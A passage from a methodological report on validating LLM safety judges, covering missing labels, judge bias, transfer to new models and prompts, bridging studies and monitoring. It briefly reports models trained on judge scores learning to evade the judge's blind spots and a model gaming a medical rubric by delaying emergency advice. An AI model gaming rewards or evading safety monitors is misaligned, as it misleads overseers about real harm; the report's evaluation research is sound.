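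This rule catches an error only when the models disagree. Clegg and colleagues describe a patient who once took bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave the lungs vulnerable to high oxygen levels for years. If the anesthetist and specialist models both overlook this history, their lists match and nobody checks the case. To find such errors, reviewers would also need to read a random sample of the cases where the lists match. The proposal is a worked design with no measurements of how many errors the rule would catch.

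Having people review every disagreement between judges could produce more work than they can do. In *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), three language models judged about 280,000 responses and were unanimous on only about 22% of them. Reviewing the rest at two minutes each would take about 7,300 hours. Two of those judges were small models, and stronger ones would probably agree more often. Even so, an evaluator should measure the disagreement rate in a pilot before promising to review every disagreement.

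### The same label nearly every time

If a judge passes 9,990 of 10,000 conversations, either the assistant is very safe or the judge can't recognize the harm. These results alone can't show which is true, so evaluators should also test the judge on a set that includes known unsafe conversations. A judge that always answers "safe" would fail a minimum sensitivity requirement, but evaluators should give it a separate status because the cause is often simple and easy to fix.

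A software fault can make a verdict category look empty. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a run in which a judge appeared to mark 190 of a small model's trivia answers correct, 10 retracted and none incorrect, although the researchers had already read wrong answers in the transcripts. Their program searched each verdict for the word "CORRECT", which also appears inside "INCORRECT". A safety evaluator could make the same mistake with "SAFE" and "UNSAFE".

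A judge may also have no rule for the harm in question. Indira Saravanan and Fraser used three safety classifiers. One of them, Google's ShieldGemma, checked four policies: dangerous content, harassment, hate speech and sexually explicit material. On questions about fraud and scams, it flagged 0.2% of responses, while the other two flagged 14.8% and 16.2%. The study counted a response as unsafe when at least two classifiers flagged it, so on fraud the other two almost always both had to flag a response for it to count. Across all harms, ShieldGemma flagged 16.9%, which falls between the other two classifiers' overall rates and looks normal. Evaluators therefore have to check the spread of labels separately for each endpoint.

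### Outputs without a score

A judge may refuse to answer, run out of space before reaching a verdict, or return something the software can't read. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) records refusals separately from malformed answers. This distinction is useful because a second attempt may fix a malformed answer, while a refusal may depend on the text's content and is likely to happen again.

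Menezes, Cardoso and Porto (2026), in *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2*, found that their judge refused to score two of six safety items, whatever the tested model had replied. The software treated the refusals as normal responses, so the averages in this study and eight earlier reports covered only four items, with no indication that two were missing. On those four items, their model averaged 9.00 out of 10 and a competitor averaged 9.75. Each missing score could be anywhere from 1 to 10, so the six-item averages could be 6.3 to 9.3 for their model and 6.8 to 9.8 for the competitor. Menezes and colleagues now print the number of scored items beside each average and count the judge's refusals.

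#### What happens when a blank becomes a value

Suppose 200 of 10,000 test conversations (2%) contain usable help with fraud. The judge returns no label for 100 conversations, 60 of them unsafe, because its provider's filter reacts to detailed scam scripts. Assume it labels all the others correctly. If the evaluators count the blanks as safe, they report 1.4%. Leaving the blanks out also gives 1.4% (140 of 9,900), and counting them as unsafe gives 2.4%. The first two methods put the assistant well below a release limit of 2%.

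If the judge flags k of N conversations and leaves m without a label, the flagged rate with every label present would lie between

k / N and (k + m) / N

The distance between the bounds equals the unscored share, so losing 1% of the labels matters a great deal when the limit is 2%. The best solution here is for people to label all 100 blanks, which would take them less than three and a half hours.

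RAG-Safety-Bench shows how much a default value can matter. A judge labeled each of 6,920 answers "true" if it conveyed the specific harmful information that the question asked for, and "false" if it did not. The judge returned an empty label for 5% of the answers, or about 346, and Indira Saravanan and Fraser counted these as "false", which is the most favorable assumption for the models. The table gives their published rates, averaged over five models, and the rates that would result if every empty label belonged to the group in that row and should have been "true".

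| Answers | Reported rate | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 24.3% | 29.3% |
| Model given an article containing the answer | 66.2% | 86.2% |
| Model given related articles without the answer | 12.4% | 32.4% |
| Model given no articles | 16.9% | 36.9% |

The main result is that models gave the harmful information far more often when an article contained it than when they had no articles. Even under the least favorable assignment of the empty labels, the gap is about 29 points. The smaller difference between related articles and no articles could reverse if about 80 of the empty labels were wrong in the same direction. The order of Llama and Phi when the article contains the answer could also reverse, because a single response separates them.

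These are extreme cases, and the real effect is probably much smaller. But if the judge tended to return nothing when an answer was especially dangerous, "false" would be wrong most often where the harm was greatest. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, describes a similar problem in a training example for drug trials, in which a cancer drug's results were hard to interpret because the analysis treated deaths as missing data.

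A default can also cause an undercount. A second judge in RAG-Safety-Bench sorted 4,065 refusals by reason, and the 4% with empty labels defaulted to "other". When Indira Saravanan and Fraser read responses in that category, most looked like refusals on safety grounds, so the default probably understated how often models refused for that reason.

When few scores are missing, a worst-case calculation can quickly show whether they could change the results. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), a study of bias in seven judges, reports that fewer than 3% of each judge's outputs lacked a readable score. Between 0.1% and 0.8% were cut off at the length limit, and treating all of those as maximally biased would change the main measurements by less than 0.02.

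#### An interval that is too wide

The fraud judge's first corrected estimate was 2%, with an interval from 0% to 7.3%. If the evaluators had required an interval no wider than plus or minus one percentage point, they would report the endpoint as not applicable for lack of data and still publish the interval. They could then have people label 1,000 conversations, with extra labels for those the judge flagged, which would narrow the interval to about 1.5% to 2.5%.

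The narrower interval still includes the 2% limit, but the endpoint now has a score. The evaluators have measured the rate fairly well but can't show that it is low enough. Calling the endpoint "not applicable" would omit an unwelcome result.

### What happens to a composite score

Many evaluations combine their endpoints into one number. If an endpoint drops out, the usual method is to spread its weight over the others:

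composite = Σ (weight × score) / Σ weight, over the scored endpoints

*InvisibleBench* (2025), a test for AI systems that support caregivers, declares a dimension not applicable when a scenario doesn't involve it, so that results stay on a scale from 0 to 100. This is reasonable when the dimension doesn't apply, but it can badly mislead readers when the evaluators failed to measure it.

Suppose an assistant scores 95, 90, 85 and 40 on four equally weighted endpoints, for a composite of 77.5. If the evaluators can't score the last endpoint and average the other three, the composite rises to 90, though the assistant hasn't changed. This method assumes that the missing score equals the average of the others. The missing score could be anything from 0 to 100, so the evaluators should report that the composite lies between 67.5 and 92.5. To compare two assistants, they should use only the endpoints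 that both have scores for, and say which ones they dropped.

High scores on other endpoints should not make up for a failed or missing critical one. In the York design, a risk list that misses one critical safety rule but is otherwise perfect would get a weighted score of 82 out of 100, in the "medium" band. Clegg and colleagues therefore cap such a score at 69, which puts it in the "low" band and sends the case to a person. A safety evaluation could similarly withhold its composite whenever a critical endpoint has no score.

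### Could evaluators use the status to hide bad results?

A developer who expects a bad result has an incentive to declare the endpoint "not applicable". The developer could raise the agreement minimum after seeing the labels, or choose a judge too weak to meet its floor.

Clinical trial investigators face the same temptation, and regulators address it mainly by requiring decisions in advance. EMA's *Guideline on Missing Data in Confirmatory Clinical Trials* (2010) states that "just ignoring missing data is not an acceptable option". Investigators must choose their methods before the trial, so that the results can't influence the choice, and must plan further analyses that test other assumptions. EMA recommends that they explore assumptions from pessimistic to optimistic while designing the trial. It sets no maximum amount of missing data, but a favorable decision must rest on an analysis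 that excludes important bias toward the new drug. FDA also wants the plan for a biomarker study to cover missing data, and prefers that applicants write it before they can see which results belong to which patients.

Reporting rules make it harder to drop an outcome unnoticed. CONSORT (2025), a checklist for reports of randomized trials, includes the number of participants analyzed and the number with available data for each primary and secondary outcome. An AI evaluation could report the same two counts for each originally planned endpoint, along with the reason for any exclusion. Bellibatlu and colleagues do something similar when they measure how much rewording an instruction changes a judge's verdicts. If a judge gives the same verdict on fewer than 90% of identical prompts, they publish its result but draw no conclusion from it, because rewording can look harmless when the verdicts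 already vary that much without it.

Rules set in advance can't cover every case. EMA acknowledges that the planned methods may not be enough if the missing data turn out differently than expected, so evaluators need some freedom to change the plan, provided they disclose and justify the change.

Such rules also don't stop a developer from choosing a weak judge in advance. A better protection is to count a missing score as the endpoint's worst-case value whenever a release decision depends on that endpoint, unless the behavior can't occur. The developer then gains nothing by declaring the endpoint not applicable when a judge fails, and has a reason to pay for human scoring. This will sometimes delay a safe version, which seems acceptable for endpoints that decide a release but too harsh for minor ones.

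### Four endpoints for the fraud example

The figures below are made-up examples for chat assistant A, which has no tools. The evaluators require a sensitivity of at least 80% for the judge and an alpha of at least 0.6 for agreement among human raters.

| Endpoint | Finding | Status | Best to worst case | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives usable help with fraud | 1,000 human labels narrowed the interval enough | Scored: 2.0% | 1.5% to 2.5% | Report that A has not been shown to meet the 2% limit |
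| Sends money or messages for the tester | A has no tools, and testers could not make it act | Not applicable: cannot occur | None | Test again if A gets tools |
| Encourages dishonesty | Three raters had an alpha of 0.14 on 200 random conversations | Not applicable: no reference label | 1.5% to 30% | Define a narrower endpoint |
| Gives usable help with romance scams | The judge caught 41 of 60 unsafe conversations, or 68% | Not applicable: judge below floor | 0% to 100% | Have people score the 1,500 romance scam conversations |

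For dishonesty, the best case counts only the three conversations that all three raters called unsafe, and the worst case counts the 60 that at least one rater called unsafe. About 13% of the individual labels were "unsafe", so rarity doesn't explain the low agreement. The range for romance scams is wide because the evaluators have agreed not to rely on the judge's labels. Human scoring would take one reader about 50 hours, and if the developer won't pay for it, the developer can't make a separate claim about romance scams.

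The evaluators might replace "encourages dishonesty" with "urges the tester to go ahead with a fraud". Because they would choose that wording after reading A's replies, they could steer it, even unintentionally, toward something A rarely does. They should therefore test the new endpoint on new conversations and keep the old one in the published table.

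## How far validity extends to other models, prompts, harms and uses

The fraud judge's context of use covers one chat assistant, English conversations and four kinds of fraud, and it excludes training the assistant on the scores. The developer may soon want the judge to score a second assistant, score Spanish conversations or detect help with hacking. Each of these changes can alter the judge's error rates and needs its own kind of evidence.

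### Five scorers for the same replies

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested how much a safety score depends on the benchmark's prompts and scorer. They took five popular benchmarks whose harm categories are based on AI companies' usage policies, and split each into a set of prompts and a scorer (the judge model with its instructions, rubric, scale and threshold). They ran all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer on 13 open models: four ordinary chat models, three variants altered to stop refusing, and six popular fine-tuned versions. Each model answered each prompt once and all five scorers graded that same answer, so differences between scorers could only come from the scoring.

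The table shows what happened to the answers to one benchmark's prompts, those of ForbiddenQuestions.

| Scorer | Judge model | What it looks for | Share scored unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | ChatGLM2-6B | Any answer to the question | 97.4% |
| StrongREJECT | GPT-4o-mini | A specific, convincing answer | About 45% |
| HarmEval | GPT-4o-mini | Anything that raises an ethical concern | About 35% |
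| HEx-PHI | GPT-4o-mini | A high degree of policy-violating help | About 29% |
| JailbreakBench | Llama-3-70B | Specific harmful details | About 12% |

The ForbiddenQuestions scorer also flagged nearly everything on the other prompt sets. Its scores barely differed between models, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left it out of comparisons between models. Three of the other scorers use the same judge model, but their rates range from 29% to 45%, so the gap must come from the rubric, instructions or scale.

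A model's unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 0.155 when Khan and Hadfield-Menell changed only the scorer, and 0.099 when they changed only the prompts. They call this comparison suggestive because the scorer mattered more for only 8 of the 13 models (p = 0.05) and their design can't separate the effects of the scorer's parts. The study also has no human labels, so it doesn't show which scorer is right. Unsafe rates from JailbreakBench's scorer varied least across prompt sets, which they attribute to its strict threshold, but rates also have less room to vary when a scorer flags few replies.

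An evaluator therefore can't use a judge validated for one benchmark to score another's endpoint just because both benchmarks are meant to measure harmfulness. Khan and Hadfield-Menell suggest that evaluations used in governance may need "judge qualification procedures", though they don't propose a pass mark. These procedures would include validation on current models' outputs, results for each harm category, checks on wordy replies and on refusals with explanations, and a procedure for borderline cases.

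### Another target system

The same study ranked the 13 models by safety under every combination except those using the ForbiddenQuestions scorer. Gemma 2 was always among the three safest, and two of the variants altered to stop refusing were always among the four least safe. Rankings in the middle were much less stable than those at the extremes, and one model fine-tuned for finance ranged over nine positions. A developer choosing between two similar assistants is usually comparing models in the middle of the ranking.

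These changes in rank could come from the prompts as well as the scorers. *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of chatbots acting as counselors, isolates the judges better because two judges labeled the same counselor messages as harmful or not. Their agreement ranged from 41% to 62%, depending on which model had written the messages. Random labeling would give about 50% agreement, so at least one judge was unreliable even at 62%.

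In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) collected 6,642 human labels on replies from four open models. The models had received harmful requests either directly or through one of several attacks designed to get past their safeguards. On a sample balanced between harmful and harmless replies, four safety judges did only slightly better than guessing on average. For replies to direct requests, one judge was right 45% of the time on Llama and 58% of the time on a larger Gemma model.

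The title overstates the result. People labeled only replies that a fifth judge had flagged, which removed most of the plain refusals that judges tend to get right. The four judges' accuracy on all replies would be much higher, and the sample excludes any harm that the fifth judge missed. The study does show that the four judges were poor at separating real harm from false alarms among the flagged replies. For rare harms, the reported rate often depends on this distinction.

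Some safety tests draw many replies to each request and count a failure if the judge flags any of them, which makes false alarms more likely. A judge with a specificity of 0.95 will flag at least one of 20 safe replies 64% of the time, assuming its errors are independent. Schwinn and colleagues found that, on one model, an attack that relied on heavy sampling looked the most successful of those they compared, but came last after they corrected for false alarms. An evaluator who moves from scoring single replies to scoring "any of 20" has changed the endpoint, even if the judge and the target system are the same.

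If the judge returns a numerical score, evaluators should check whether unsafe replies from the new system still tend to score higher than safe ones. The usual measure is the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a random unsafe reply outscores a random safe one. One of Schwinn and colleagues' judges had areas between 0.48 and 0.64 on Llama's replies, where 0.5 is guessing, and no threshold can make such scores useful. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) found that harm scores taken from a model's internal activity could still rank new data well when the old threshold no longer worked. On one new data set, a threshold set in advance caught 3% of harmful prompts, when one suited to the new data would have caught 25%. Evaluators can fix this by setting a new threshold on one labeled sample from the new system and testing it on a second.

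### Other prompts

A judge may also do worse on the same target system when people ask for harmful help differently. *SciIntBench* (Meguimtsop, Pacheco and Acuna, 2026) tested whether 16 models refuse to help with research misconduct, such as inventing missing results. It used 270 scenarios, each with four improper versions, ranging from open to disguised, and one legitimate version. GPT-5.5 was the main judge, and three people labeled about 1,000 replies.

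| Version of the request | Judge agrees with majority of people | Kappa | All three people agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most overt | 87.5% | 0.62 | 79.5% |
| Overt | 93.0% | 0.86 | 92.5% |
| Covert | 77.7% | 0.55 | 77.2% |
| Most covert | 96.5% | 0.91 | 94.0% |
| Legitimate | 99.0% | 0.87 | 98.0% |

Agreement was weak on covert requests, which the overall kappa of 0.86 doesn't show. It was nearly perfect on the most covert requests, so agreement didn't fall steadily as requests became more disguised. The wording of the requests may explain this. The covert version often asks how to present something, and advice on that can be partly legitimate. The most covert version asks for a finished product, such as a row of a results table, so a judge can more easily see whether the model supplied it. People also agreed least often on the covert version, which suggests that a clearer rubric would help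 more than a stronger judge.

C-SafeQA, a Chinese benchmark published in September 2026, compares plain questions with disguised ones. Its paper, *Who judges the judges?*, is separate from the work on regulatory monitoring mentioned earlier, which has the same main title. The researchers wrote 538 questions and statements based on a company's safety policy and used 21 kinds of rewriting to produce 8,877 disguised versions. Four models answered all of them, and seven safety judges labeled the answers. For plain questions, the judge's label conflicted with the reference label on fewer than 8% of answers in 40 of the 49 combinations of judge and harm category. For disguised questions, the conflict rate rose in 45 of the 49. The rate for disguised questions was between 14% and 24% for every judge except PolyGuard, which flagged most of the safe answers too.

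Much of that rise may come from there being more unsafe answers to miss, rather than from worse judging. About 2% of the answers to plain questions were unsafe, compared with 20% for disguised ones. On disguised questions, Qwen3Guard caught 45% of unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 7% of safe ones. If it had those error rates on both sets, its labels would differ from the reference on about 8% of answers to plain questions and 16% of answers to disguised ones.

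The best judge caught 64% of unsafe answers to disguised questions overall, but no judge caught more than 14% for one kind of rewriting and 26% for another. Those two kinds also produced the most unsafe answers. An evaluator who adds a new type of prompt should therefore label enough unsafe cases of that type to test the judge on it separately.

Some of these misses may be disagreements about policy. C-SafeQA counts a faithful translation of a harmful statement as unsafe, including a translation of a statement that calls smoking a pleasure and dismisses its dangers. A judge trained under another company's policy could reasonably judge that translation safe. The reference labels came mainly from language models, and experts checked only 20% of the answers on which the first three models agreed.

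### Another harm

Khan and Hadfield-Menell also tested whether a category such as "fraud" means the same thing in different benchmarks. For each of ten harms, they calculated how closely the benchmarks' rankings of the 13 models correlated. They compared this with how closely the rankings for different harms correlated within a single benchmark. If the category's name describes what the benchmarks measure, the correlation between benchmarks for the same harm should be higher.

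| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

Only four of the ten harms passed, and three of those did so by less than 0.01. Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat the analysis as exploratory, partly because they matched categories by name, and categories with the same name may contain different prompts. The failures are more convincing than the passes because the gaps are large. The researchers read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most and found many borderline cases. For example, some scorers penalized a general explanation of how surveillance cameras can reveal private information, while others penalized only step-by-step instructions.

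Even the fraud result concerns only the order of the models. Two scorers could rank all 13 models identically while one reported rates five times as high as the other. The fraud result gives no reason to expect the fraud judge to have the same error rates on another benchmark's fraud prompts.

Adding a new harm means repeating most of the original work, including writing a definition, checking that people can agree on it and collecting a full set of reference labels. Adding a new variety of the same harm is easier. The existing definition of fraud covers fake concert tickets, for example, so the evaluators need only test whether the judge recognizes such cases.

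### A change of style

A new version of an assistant may write in a different style even if it gives the same help, and in 2025 a change in style could strongly affect safety judges. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judges to compare a reply with a copy of itself that began with an apology. The right answer was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time, and one other judge tended to choose the original. In a more realistic test with replies from two different models, adding apologies to one model's replies changed its win rate by 10 to 15 percentage points under the five most sensitive judges. Changing the order of the replies had an effect of up to 29 points.

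Judges that agreed more with people were not reliably less sensitive to style. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest this is because a judge can score well by recognizing apologies if most of the safe replies in a labeled set contain one. Such a judge will agree less with people when it evaluates a system that refuses without apologizing, or that apologizes and helps anyway.

All 11 judges are now old, and at least one newer judge seems less easily swayed. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial safety judge called Jev and found that adding a sentence claiming a harmful reply was safe rarely changed Jev's label. An evaluator can run a similar check on any judge by rewriting some labeled conversations in the new version's style, having a person confirm that the rewrites give the same help as the originals, and counting how many of the judge's labels change.

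### A judge related to the system it scores

The fraud judge comes from a different model family than chat assistant A. If the developer uses it on an assistant from the judge's own family, the judge may be too lenient. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, calls this a conflict of interest.

Favoritism is easy to confuse with quality, since a judge may prefer its own family's replies because they are better. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, separated the two by comparing different judges on the same family's replies. If P(j, f) is the average support that a judge from family j gives to replies from family f, then

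family lift = P(f, f) − average of P(j, f) over the other judge families

The Qwen judge gave Qwen's replies a support score of 0.62, while judges from the other three families gave them 0.54, a lift of 0.08. Comparing the Qwen judge's scores for Qwen with its scores for other models would have given 0.16, mainly because Qwen's replies were strong. All four families showed a lift, from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. The judges compared overall quality rather than safety.

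Clearer criteria don't remove judges' bias toward their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) gave judges criteria that a program could verify, such as whether code passes a test. GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. This ratio makes the bias look worse than it is because it compares small error rates, and GPT-5 got 97% of all verdicts right. Part of the cause may be that a model that misreads a task when writing code misreads it again when grading. On a medical benchmark, the bias changed some models' scores by up to 10 points, although a few judges were harder on their own replies. Panels of judges reduced the bias but did not eliminate it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), another medical study, hiding which model wrote a reply removed only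 about 8% of the bias.

Studies of safety labels have found less of this bias. Neither *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, nor *MHSafeEval* found a strong model-family pattern. In *SciIntBench*, GPT-5.5 reported refusals in OpenAI models' replies about one percentage point more often than Claude Opus 4.7 did. These studies mostly compare judges with one another, so they could miss a leniency that all the judges share. The difference still makes sense, because Pombal and colleagues also found the bias to be worst when a judge chooses between two replies and milder when it scores them one at a time.

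For the fraud endpoint, using a related judge would probably have little effect on the reported rate. If the judge missed 15% of unsafe conversations instead of 10%, the flagged share would fall by only 0.1 percentage points when 2% are unsafe. A preference judge is a greater concern, because a seven-point lift could decide a close comparison between two companies' assistants. The simplest precaution is to use an unrelated judge. Otherwise, evaluators should have people label replies from related and unrelated systems and compare how often the judge wrongly passes each group.

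### From measuring to selecting and training

So far the judge has been used only to measure, but a developer could also use it to select a system prompt. Suppose the developer writes 20 versions of A's system prompt, runs 1,000 test conversations with each, and keeps the version that the judge flags least. Even if all 20 have the same true rate of 2%, chance alone would give the selected version a flagged share of about 5.2% instead of the usual 6.7%. Testing that version on new conversations would show that its low share was luck. But if it gives fraud help in a form that the judge tends to miss, the judge will flag fewer of the new conversations too.

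Abou Mrad and colleagues build their argument on this difference. They add a third role to the informing and selecting roles described earlier, which is supplying labels or rewards for training. When a judge only informs, a clinician can look at the case and decide what to fix. When the judge's verdict alone is enough to change the system, the judge becomes part of the treatment it was supposed to measure. Agreement with clinicians shows how closely the judge matches them on cases like those tested. It doesn't show that the changed system is better, which requires evidence that depends on neither the judge nor the process that selected the change.

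In one cited study, the training reward added up points for separate items in a medical rubric. The model learned to delay the decisive instruction, such as calling emergency services, and made up the lost points with extra advice. Its answers became less appropriate than before this training when judged on physicians' criteria that the training had not used.

Abou Mrad and colleagues propose testing the changed system against the one it replaces, on sealed cases that nobody used in development. The assessors should have no role in building the judge or choosing the version, and should not know which system produced the output they are reading. Once the results have guided a revision, the next test needs new cases, as it would with a judge's own test set. If a developer claims that a judge's labels can replace people's labels in training, they propose training two models that differ only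 in which labels they use, with a non-inferiority margin set in advance. None of the medical studies they reviewed had isolated the effect of the labels in this way. They acknowledge that nobody has tested whether their requirements are practical, and training a second model would be expensive.

Lee, Moon and colleagues measured how a judge's errors change when models are trained on its scores. Before training, the judge, Jev, confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful replies and never confidently flagged a harmless one. The researchers then trained two small open models, using the probability that Jev assigned to a reply being harmless as the reward on harmful prompts. In the main run, harmful replies that Jev confidently passed fell from 1.48% to 0.54% of all replies to harmful prompts, and they fell in all 11 such runs. In most of them, though, these replies became a larger share of the remaining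 harmful replies, because training removed the ones Jev could detect faster than the ones it couldn't. A developer who corrected a trained model's measured harm rate using the sensitivity Jev had before the models were trained would therefore underestimate the remaining harm.

The same judge did worse when the researchers turned its probability into a yes-or-no reward. The rate of confidently passed harmful responses rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points in the two runs. A standard attack benchmark would not have revealed this increase, because the share of successful attacks fell from 29% to about 16%. Approval of a judge for one kind of training reward therefore shouldn't cover its use for another.

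These figures rely on harm labels from another model, Qwen3Guard. When two people checked a sample from other runs, they confirmed only 13% of the replies that Qwen3Guard had flagged and Jev had confidently passed, and their agreement with each other was poor (kappa 0.21). Nobody checked the yes-or-no runs by hand, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Adding a stronger judge wouldn't solve the problem either, since two frontier models caught only one of the ten confidently passed replies that people labeled harmful.

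### Bridging studies

Drug companies sometimes run a bridging study, a small extra trial that helps regulators decide whether results from patients in one region apply in another. A bridging study for a judge would use a small new set of human labels to test whether the judge's validity extends to one change while everything else stayed the same. Lee, Moon and colleagues come close to this with a rule that lists which of their checks to repeat when a judge changes. The example below adapts the bridging study to a change of target system.

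Suppose the developer wants the fraud judge to score assistant B, which uses another company's model. The evaluators keep the same locked judge, definition of fraud, test prompts, investigators, and minimums of 0.80 for sensitivity and 0.85 for specificity. They write down the pass rule before anyone labels a conversation. Two investigators then label conversations with B, without seeing the judge's labels, until they have 100 unsafe and 100 safe ones.

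The judge passes if it misses at most 13 of the unsafe conversations and wrongly flags at most 8 of the safe ones, which would put both lower 95% confidence bounds above their floors. If the judge is as accurate on B as it was on A, with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, it has about an 82% chance of passing. With only 60 unsafe conversations, it could miss at most 6, and its chance of meeting the sensitivity floor would fall from 88% to 61%.

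A bridging study therefore needs about as many unsafe cases as the original test did. It takes less work because the rubric, prompts and trained investigators already exist. Labeling the final 200 conversations takes the two investigators about 13 hours in total. Finding the unsafe ones may take longer, and the evaluators will have to oversample again without relying on the judge's flags.

A pass would show that the judge still meets its floors on B. As with A, estimating how often B helps with fraud would take a larger labeled sample. If the judge fails, it remains qualified for A.

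When a judge passes a test with one thing changed, the result covers only that change. Schwinn and colleagues found that the effect of an attack on a judge's accuracy depended on which model was under attack, so a judge that handles two changes separately may still fail when they are combined. If the judge passes on model B in English and on model A in Spanish, the evaluators still have to test it on model B in Spanish.

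A bridging study can't justify using a judge's scores for training in advance, because the replies that training will produce don't exist yet. Before releasing the trained assistant, the developer would have to do a trial run, have people label a random sample of its replies, and compare it with the old version on sealed conversations.

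## Version changes, monitoring and who grants qualification

A judge can lose its qualification even if the evaluators don't change it. The vendor hosting the fraud judge's model may update the model, or a new version of chat assistant A may write replies unlike the ones the investigators labeled. Evaluators need to test their own changes before using them and keep checking for changes nobody announced.

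### Which changes need a new test

A lock has to cover more than the model's name and the prompt. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from nine countries and the European Union, tells evaluators to record the provider, the exact version of their code and every scoring setting. The provider matters because two companies can serve the same model but set different limits on text length, or one can store the model's numbers at lower precision. Even with random sampling turned off, a model's answers can vary with how the provider groups requests.

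The table classifies changes to the fraud judge as minor or major, following the regulatory distinction. The regression set is a fixed collection of labeled conversations for which the evaluators have stored the qualified judge's answers.

| Change | Class | What the evaluators do |
|---|---|---|
| Repair to the program that reads verdicts | Minor | Rerun the regression set and explain every label that changes |
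| Same model from another provider | Minor if the rerun passes | Rerun the regression set, allowing only the judge's usual variation between runs |
| New threshold | Major | Choose it on tuning data, then test it on unused labeled conversations |
| Prompt edit, including new examples or a new order of questions | Major | Test both floors again, with separate results for each kind of fraud |
| New version of the judge model, or a different model | Major | Test both floors again, as for a prompt edit |
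| New rubric or definition of unsafe | New qualification | Collect new reference labels and set new floors |

Prompt edits belong in the major class because an average can hide their effects. *Who judges the judges?*, the study on regulatory monitoring, tested four small models as judges of whether replies met rules on topics such as privacy. Adding five worked examples per rule to the prompt changed one model's overall agreement with the reference labels by only 0.2 percentage points, but agreement rose by 43.7 points on prompt injection (instructions that try to hijack a model) and fell by 30 points on human oversight. Reordering four yes-or-no questions cut another model's agreement on privacy from 77.5% to 52.5%.

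Retesting an edited judge takes less labeling than the original validation, because people need to read only the conversations on which the old and new versions differ. Suppose a fraud judge has labeled 10,000 stored conversations, 200 of them unsafe, and an edit to its prompt changes 120 of those labels. Two investigators can each label all 120 conversations in four hours. They find that the new version removes 100 false alarms but misses 20 frauds that the old one caught. It is right on 80 more conversations, but its sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%, so it no longer exceeds a floor of 0.80.

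Evaluators should compare each new version with the judge as it was qualified. If they compare it only with the previous version, five edits that each lower sensitivity by one point can all pass. PathAI promised regulators a similar cumulative check for AIM-NASH.

### Models that a vendor controls

A hosted model can change under the same name. OpenAI notes in its GPT-5.6 system card that comparison figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ from the figures published at launch. An evaluator who uses a hosted model as a judge should request a dated version and, even then, have the judge label the same set of about 200 stored conversations before and after each batch of scoring. If the labels change more than they usually do between runs, the evaluator should set the batch aside until someone finds the cause.

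Running a downloaded model prevents the vendor from changing it, but other faults can still occur. The International Network warns that evaluators who host models themselves are at particular risk of running them in a degraded state, for example because of a software bug or a badly formatted prompt.

When a vendor retires the model behind a judge, the judge's qualification ends for new work. The evaluators should keep the transcripts and the judge's outputs, and run the old and replacement judges on the same conversations while both are available. Otherwise they can't tell whether a later change in the measured fraud rate came from the assistant or from the new judge.

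They can also prepare for the replacement. Medical device makers can give the FDA a predetermined change control plan, which describes expected changes and how the maker will test them. Friends of Cancer Research proposes similar plans for biomarkers, and the Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy suggests such plans could cover changes in measuring tools. A plan for the fraud judge could specify the likely replacement model, the sealed test set and the pass rule before the vendor announces a retirement date.

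### Monitoring and suspension

Stored conversations can reveal a change in the judge but not in what the assistant writes. People have to keep labeling random samples of new conversations to detect that second kind of change. The fraud investigators already do this if they use the two-stage method, labeling about 400 flagged conversations and 600 passed ones for each version of the assistant. The same labels show whether the judge still meets the minimum sensitivity of 0.80 and specificity of 0.85.

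False alarms are easy to monitor. With 400 labeled flags, the evaluators can estimate the false-alarm rate to within about half a percentage point and suspend the judge if the rate exceeds 15%. Misses are much harder to monitor because so few appear among the 600 passed conversations. The table shows how well two suspension rules would work if 2% of conversations were unsafe.

| Passed conversations labeled | Suspend the judge at | Chance of suspension if sensitivity is still 90% | Chance if sensitivity has fallen to 70% |
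|---|---|---|---|
| 600, from one version | 4 misses | 4% | 54% |
| 1,800, from three versions | 8 misses | 4% | 89% |

With the first rule, the evaluators would overlook a serious decline almost half the time. The second is far more reliable, but by the time it detects the decline, the developer may have released two versions while relying on a failing judge. If a new version writes very differently from the last, the evaluators shouldn't wait for misses to accumulate. They should run a bridging study with 100 fresh unsafe conversations before release to check whether the judge still catches them.

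Once the evaluators suspend the judge, they report the endpoint as "not applicable: judge below floor" until people score it or a repaired judge passes. They must also re-examine every figure that relied on the judge since its last successful check, and publish a dated correction if one changes. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a change log that could carry such corrections. In an entry from September 9, six days after publication, OpenAI expanded on the limits of the alignment tests and warned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

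### A runtime framework with 49 reference cases

*Who judges the judges?* presents GovLLM, an open-source system that monitors AI models while people use them. A model starts in a test zone, where judges score its replies against criteria such as transparency and data privacy. If the scores are high enough, a person decides whether to admit the model to production. The judges keep scoring it there, and the software quarantines it if its score falls below a set limit.

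The overall score is a weighted average across criteria, Σ wᵢ × sᵢ, and each criterion also has its own minimum. Several judges can score the same reply, and GovLLM measures their disagreement as

σ² = average of (one judge's score − the panel's mean score)²

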